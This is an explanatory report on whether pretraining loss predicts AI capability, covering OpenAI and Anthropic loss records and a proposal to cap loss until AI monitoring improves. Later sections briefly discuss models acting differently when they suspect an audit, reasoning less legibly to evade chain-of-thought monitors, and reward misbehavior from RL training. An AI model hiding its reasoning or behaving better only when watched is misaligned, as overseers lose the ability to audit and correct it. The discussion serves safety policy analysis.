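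A language model can improve even after its loss has reached the lowest possible value. For example, a network that has memorized every sentence of a very small language makes the same predictions as one that has learned the grammar, but the second will probably be easier to adapt to a new task. Liu and colleagues found that "flatter" models, whose loss changes little when their weights are slightly altered, transferred better. They also proved that ordinary training with small random batches of text favors flatter models.

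Large language models haven't reached the lowest achievable loss, so the effect may be smaller for them. Even so, two base models with equal losses might respond differently to the same post-training.

Across models from many developers, loss has nonetheless predicted average ability well. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Yuzhen Huang, Jinghan Zhang and colleagues compared about thirty public base models on 12 benchmarks. They also measured how well each model compressed fresh text related to the benchmarks, such as code for the programming tests. Average scores rose almost linearly as compression improved, with a correlation of about −0.95 between compressed size and score.

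This seems to conflict with *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, which reports a correlation of only 0.36 between loss on web pages and the ranking of 18 reasoning models. Differences in post-training explain part of the gap, and the narrower range of models may explain much of the rest. If the scores of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.95 with loss, the variation that loss doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 4.7 points. In a group of similar models, differences in loss might account for a standard deviation of only 3 points. If the unexplained variation stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.54. Loss can therefore distinguish a weak model from a strong one but be of little use for choosing between two strong ones.

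Training data is probably the most important source of difference between base models. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from designs, so data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from 2019 to 2025 on a logarithmic scale.

Their oldest text collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. Filtering like this can improve a model's ability while raising its loss. If a developer replaces shopping pages with textbooks, the model may get worse at predicting random web pages but better at answering exam questions. Someone who compared the two models by their loss on random web pages would then choose the one that does worse on exams.

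A better text collection helped an old design about as much as a new one. A statistical model that adds the separate effects of data and design explains 88 percent of the variation in scores.

The largest of these training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about two million times fewer than the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think their method undervalues better designs, whose main benefit has been to keep very large training runs from failing. So the factors of 12 and 3.7 may not hold for the leading companies' models.

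### Whether a low loss guarantees a minimum of ability

According to Faisal, Kaplan writes that loss "tends to" set a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. A model with a low loss should have at least a certain level of ability, but one with a high loss may be more capable than its loss suggests.

The evidence for the second half is strong. Models with a base loss of about 0.90 scored 127, 142.5 and 149, and nobody could have predicted those differences from the loss alone. A developer can also raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining and training with an objective other than next-token prediction. A developer could also move some next-token training into the reinforcement-learning stage, after companies usually measure loss.

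Each base model probably has a limit on how capable post-training can make it, and some may never be able to match o3. In the formula for reinforcement learning, a base model that never solves a problem gains nothing from training on it, and nobody has produced a model like o3 from a base as weak as GPT-2. The limit depends on post-training methods, which are still improving, and we can't tell from the loss where it is.

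The lower bound is harder to test. In any list of models already measured, the lowest score among those below a given loss is automatically a lower bound, so the bound is only informative if it also holds for new models. Judging by GPT-4.5, for example, a later OpenAI model with a loss below 0.876 and competent post-training should score at least 137.

Anthropic's figures include one case where a model with lower loss scored lower on the AECI. Opus 5.5 has a loss of 0.243 and scores 177.4, while an internal model from August 2026 has a loss of 0.238 and scores 175.8. The gap is only 1.6 points, and Opus 5.5 came out a month later, so it may have had better post-training.

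A developer could cause a larger failure by training an excellent base model to refuse every question. Its base loss would still be excellent, but it would fail every benchmark. A model could also reach a low loss on one company's code by training on very similar code, yet be poor at everything else. Kaplan's "tends to" allows for such cases. The bound applies to models that developers have trained on varied text and then tried to make useful, because it is hard to predict varied text well without learning much of what people know.

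## The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic and what each step brought

OpenAI's record of base-model losses runs from GPT-3.5, from 2022, to an unreleased model from November 2026. The company scored every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. Pachocki wrote that publishing the numbers took some thought, because they show competitors where OpenAI stands, but that the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

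His post gives rounded losses, which overfeed.news lists as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics. 机器之心 gives more precise values, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, and 0.732 for the unreleased model. Since 0.761 rounds to 0.76, the mathematics probably came from GPT-6.2 Astra or another model with the same base.

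### What arrived at each loss

| Base model | Loss | New abilities | Did post-training change too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | Start of the record | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.91 | Much better exam results, useful chains of reasoning | Yes, with little effect on exam results |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 (2024 and 2025) | about 0.90, except GPT-4.5 | Hard science and programming problems | Yes, and it explains most of the gain |
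| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | Groundbreaking mathematics, major advances in cybersecurity | Yes |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | No public index score | Unknown |

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is the easiest to interpret. The loss fell by 0.08 nats, which raised the typical probability of the correct token only from 0.37 to 0.40. Yet the MMLU score rose from 70 to 86 percent. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before post-training and 74.0 percent after it. The exam results therefore came mostly from pretraining, though better training text may have improved the exam scores more than the loss on code.

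Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that Pachocki also connects GPT-4's loss with the first productive chain-of-thought reasoning, which later led to reasoning models. But the first reasoning model, o1, came out 18 months after GPT-4, with nearly the same base loss. If Pachocki is right, GPT-4 already had the potential for o1's reasoning in 2023, and no test at the time could have measured it.

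Pretraining progress was flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and Don't Worry About the Vase dates its return to GPT-5.3, in 2026. Pachocki wrote that once losses fell below 0.8, OpenAI saw the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics."

It is harder to tell how much of this came from the lower loss, because post-training kept improving. Anthropic's index gives a rough upper limit. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 nats and the index score rose by about 27 points, from 149 to 176.4. Even if the lower loss caused the whole rise, each thousandth of a nat added only about 0.19 points. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, each thousandth came with a gain of 0.36 points, and at that rate GPT-6.2 Astra would have gained about 51 points. Either much of GPT-4.5's gain came from something else, or a given fall in loss now adds fewer index points.

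That doesn't make the 2026 fall in loss less valuable. Benchmarks mostly contain problems with known answers, so a model that can prove something new may score only slightly higher.

### How OpenAI's fall compares with 1.9 to 1.3

OpenAI's loss fell by 0.26 nats from GPT-3.5 to the unreleased model, less than half of the 0.6-nat drop from 1.9 to 1.3. The percentage drops are closer, at 26 and 32 percent. The typical probability of the correct token rose from 0.37 to 0.48 across OpenAI's models, a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 1.8 for the drop from 1.9 to 1.3.

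The comparison changes again if one subtracts the entropy floor, which is unknown for OpenAI's code. If the floor is 0.60, OpenAI's models cut the loss above it from 0.39 to 0.13, or by two thirds. That is the same share as a fall from 1.9 to 1.3 on text with a floor of 1.0. If the floor is 0.30, they cut the loss above it by only 37 percent.

To convert a drop of 0.26 nats on code into a drop on web pages, a researcher would have to score the same models on both texts, and the conversion might not hold for the next model. Suppose a developer doubles the share of code in its training data. Its loss on code might fall from 0.90 to 0.80 while its loss on web pages stays at 1.9. Another developer might get the same drop on code from a better network design that also lowers its loss on web pages to 1.7. The two improvements would look identical on OpenAI's chart.

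### METR's sevenfold acceleration

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, excluding the unreleased model, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since widened the estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

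The factor is this uncertain because the loss did not fall steadily in the earlier period. It dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then by less than 0.01 a year until o3. A line fitted to the whole period averages the large drop with the slow decline that followed. Starting the line at GPT-4 would give a slower early trend and a much larger acceleration. The loss accelerated with either starting point, since it fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the previous three years.

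The cause of OpenAI's improvement is harder to determine. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show whether the improvement came from larger training runs or better methods.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a user of the forum LessWrong, gives the most specific explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the ordinary improvements its researchers had collected in the meantime, and then, with a model worth scaling, used computing capacity that was already available. gw puts Spud five or six months before GPT-6.2 Astra. That is long enough for another of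 the largest training runs, which outsiders estimate take three or four months.

gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out. It does seem more likely than a permanent sevenfold speedup. It takes nothing away from the fall in loss, but it changes what we should expect next, because a backlog can only be used up once.

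Another possible explanation for the break in early 2026 is that AI systems had started to speed up the research. Pachocki thinks they could conceivably bring a rapid succession of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but this forecast is little evidence of what caused the break.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses offer a partial test of gw's explanation, because a backlog at OpenAI can't affect another company's models. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in early 2024. The three Sonnets from June 2024 to February 2025 all had 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, reached 0.237. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan writes that Anthropic already uses the November model internally.

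Anthropic's loss falls by 28 percent in total, close to OpenAI's 26 percent. The units differ, so 0.088 on Anthropic's scale can't be compared with 0.26 on OpenAI's. Percentages remove that problem, but the two losses were also measured on different text, so the near match may be a coincidence.

The yearly fall in loss is more useful for seeing the shapes of the curves. The table gives it as a percentage of the loss at the start of each period. The later period starts in February 2026 for OpenAI and April 2026 for Anthropic.

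| Company | Earlier period | Later period, released models | Later period, including unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2% | 18% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 9% | 17% |

Anthropic's acceleration is thus much smaller, and most of it depends on the unreleased models. METR similarly concluded that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to the period before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account that OpenAI was catching up. But the unreleased Claude models suggest that pretraining also got easier to improve for Anthropic, which a backlog at OpenAI can't explain.

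Anthropic's record also shows how little a single step in loss reveals about the gain in measured ability:

| Step | Fall in loss | Gain in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.000 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 | 0.029 | 29.4 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0.002 | 4.7 |
| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | 0.011 | 4.8 |
| Fable 5.2 to the unreleased November model | 0.012 | 6.9 |

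The loss fell more than five times as far from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 as from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but capability rose by almost the same amount. Developers also change post-training between releases, so these ratios don't measure how much capability each thousandth of a nat of lower loss adds.

### Why the capability indexes did not bend

OpenAI's losses suddenly began falling faster in early 2026. If lower loss makes models more capable, their scores should have started rising faster too. So far, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows such a change.

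Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation on December 5, 2026. They think models differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example in a long chain of reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base loss barely changes. The share of OpenAI's progress that came from each source may have varied over time. In an invented example, an index might gain 14 points in each of two years, with 12 from better use of output tokens and 2 from lower loss in the first year, then 5 and 9 in the second.

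METR describes the note as unfinished research that has had less review than its reports. The idea is plausible, and the earlier record supports it. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, though its base loss hardly changed that year. In 2026 the trend in loss changed without a matching change in the index. Still, the explanation requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up, and by about enough to offset it. Developers also may not have learned yet to get the most out of the new base models, in which case the scores would rise later, as they did after GPT-4.

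### Disputes over the measurement

Several critics doubt that OpenAI's losses show what they seem to show.

The oldest complaint about the chart is that it may not correct for OpenAI's switch of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens hold 10 percent more code on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 equals 0.82 on the old scale. The chart would then look flat after GPT-4 even though the model had improved. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused the break in 2026.

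Toby Ord objects that recent models train on more code, and Raschka cites choosing how much code to include as an example of the dull work that improves pretraining. Ivanov's results with open models weaken the objection but don't rule it out for OpenAI. If the company changed its data mix sharply in early 2026, its loss on code could have dropped faster than its loss on other text, and only a second loss curve, measured on other text, would reveal the difference.

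OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but doubtful. Random error alone is an unlikely cause. If the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 1 nat, the average difference has a standard error of 0.003 over 100,000 independent tokens and 0.03 over 1,000. The fall of 0.14 since o3 is more than four times the larger of these errors. The real error is larger because tokens from the same file aren't independent, but the test set would still have to be tiny for chance to produce a fall of this size.

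A small sample can also be unrepresentative. If most of it comes from a few projects, a model that has learned their conventions will look better than it is.

### Did anyone predict what would appear where?

Nothing in the record so far contradicts Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched chains of reasoning with a loss of 0.91 and new mathematics with a loss of 0.76 only after OpenAI had both models. New abilities have arrived so steadily since 2022 that almost any loss on the chart is near an impressive ability.

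Pachocki has now forecast further transformative capabilities when models enter the window from about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as saying that he doesn't know what those capabilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. Because he doesn't predict which capabilities will appear, his forecast doesn't refute Yudkowsky's remark.

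The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because post-training will improve before anyone reaches 0.70 and, judging by past improvements, would bring new abilities by itself. A fairer test would give the same post-training to two base models, one at 0.75 and one at 0.69, and check whether the second can do things that the first can't do at all. Someone would also have to list those things beforehand for the test to count against Yudkowsky.

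The window may not be far off, depending on which trend continues from the unreleased model's 0.732:

| Yearly fall in loss | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156, as since February 2026 | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 0.04, the average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 months | 16 months |
| 0.022, as from 2022 to early 2026 | 17 months | 28 months |

If gw is right about the backlog, the middle row is probably the best guess, because it spreads the burst over the years when OpenAI's researchers did the work.

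### Limits on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects this kind of auditing to work less well as loss falls, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

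If developers knew that a dangerous ability appears at a loss of 0.70, they could test for it or stop training at 0.71. They can't predict abilities from loss this way, so a loss limit is a precaution against abilities that nobody can name. In that sense Yudkowsky's complaint supports the proposal, because a benchmark can only detect abilities its makers thought of. Pachocki also values loss because it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do and because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

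His argument assumes that progress on compression is "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge." The gains from reinforcement learning at constant loss challenge this assumption. Even if the base models already had those abilities, someone monitoring the models would have been just as surprised by o1.

Abu-Fadel notes that he names neither a threshold nor a specific milestone, and doesn't explain who would check compliance. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he lists four difficulties himself: companies are hard to compare, loss isn't tied to tests that developers can act on, it doesn't reflect progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

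The first difficulty is mostly technical. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first for no good reason. Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the post wasn't a specific proposal and that the correction is easy. They are right that the correction is easy, since it only requires dividing by bytes instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think a third party could build a shared test set without much trouble.

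Kaplan raises three drawbacks that are harder to fix. The best known is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

The second is that companies could easily make their losses look worse. They could add a second training objective, switch to text diffusion (a method that doesn't predict tokens one after another), or leave the test data in a format the model isn't used to. Customers wouldn't object, because they aren't buying pretraining loss. Making a model look weaker on a capability index is harder, according to Kaplan, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie, and auditors can catch a lie more easily.

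Larsen and colleagues acknowledge the risk but think auditors could manage it by reading the training code and the data, or by training a model they suspect a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They worry more about unclear cases where no one intends to cheat, such as when a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its result on one dataset.

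Kaplan's third drawback implies that a loss limit could make AI less safe. A company that can't improve its base model will put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on a smaller and cheaper base. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, heavy training makes the resulting misbehavior worse.

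As evidence, Kaplan gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training at around the same time. Lower is better:

| Model, from the smallest base to the largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend is consistent, but four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule. Kaplan himself calls the evidence preliminary and points out that Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being in a test, so it may have behaved better because it suspected an audit. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which is what the argument is about.

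OpenAI fears the opposite risk, that a stronger base model will do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan concedes that OpenAI found models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls, and that it reported GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. He also concedes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. But he replies that monitoring models improve with pretraining too, and he thinks limiting only pretraining would be riskier. Neither company has published an experiment that compares the two risks.

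Even a limit that everyone obeyed might not last. Researchers would keep finding better training methods, and a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If gw's account is correct, OpenAI's 2026 losses are an example, because they fell much more steeply after two years of stalled pretraining. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that another country could steal the accumulated methods, which would probably end the agreement.

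Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of rapid progress outweighs the time gained before it, and a first standard could be improved later. They would like the proposal much better if it also restricted research on training algorithms. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would need more than loss limits. Ivanov's estimate that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress supports the same conclusion.

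An alternative is to limit compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ training operations, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵. Kaplan considers total training compute a much worse guide to ability than loss, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Stein-Perlman still prefers compute caps, and his second choice is delays before deployment. A cap on all the compute a company uses for research would avoid the problem Kaplan describes, because it would also count experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

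Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with or without people in the loop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. These measures relate more directly than loss to what people fear, but the capability index can still miss an ability that nobody has written a test for.

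For that reason Kaplan also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access much like an employee's, who can examine models before release. He supports a waiting period of some days between training a new internal model and using it for AI research, so that testers have time to find out what it can do.
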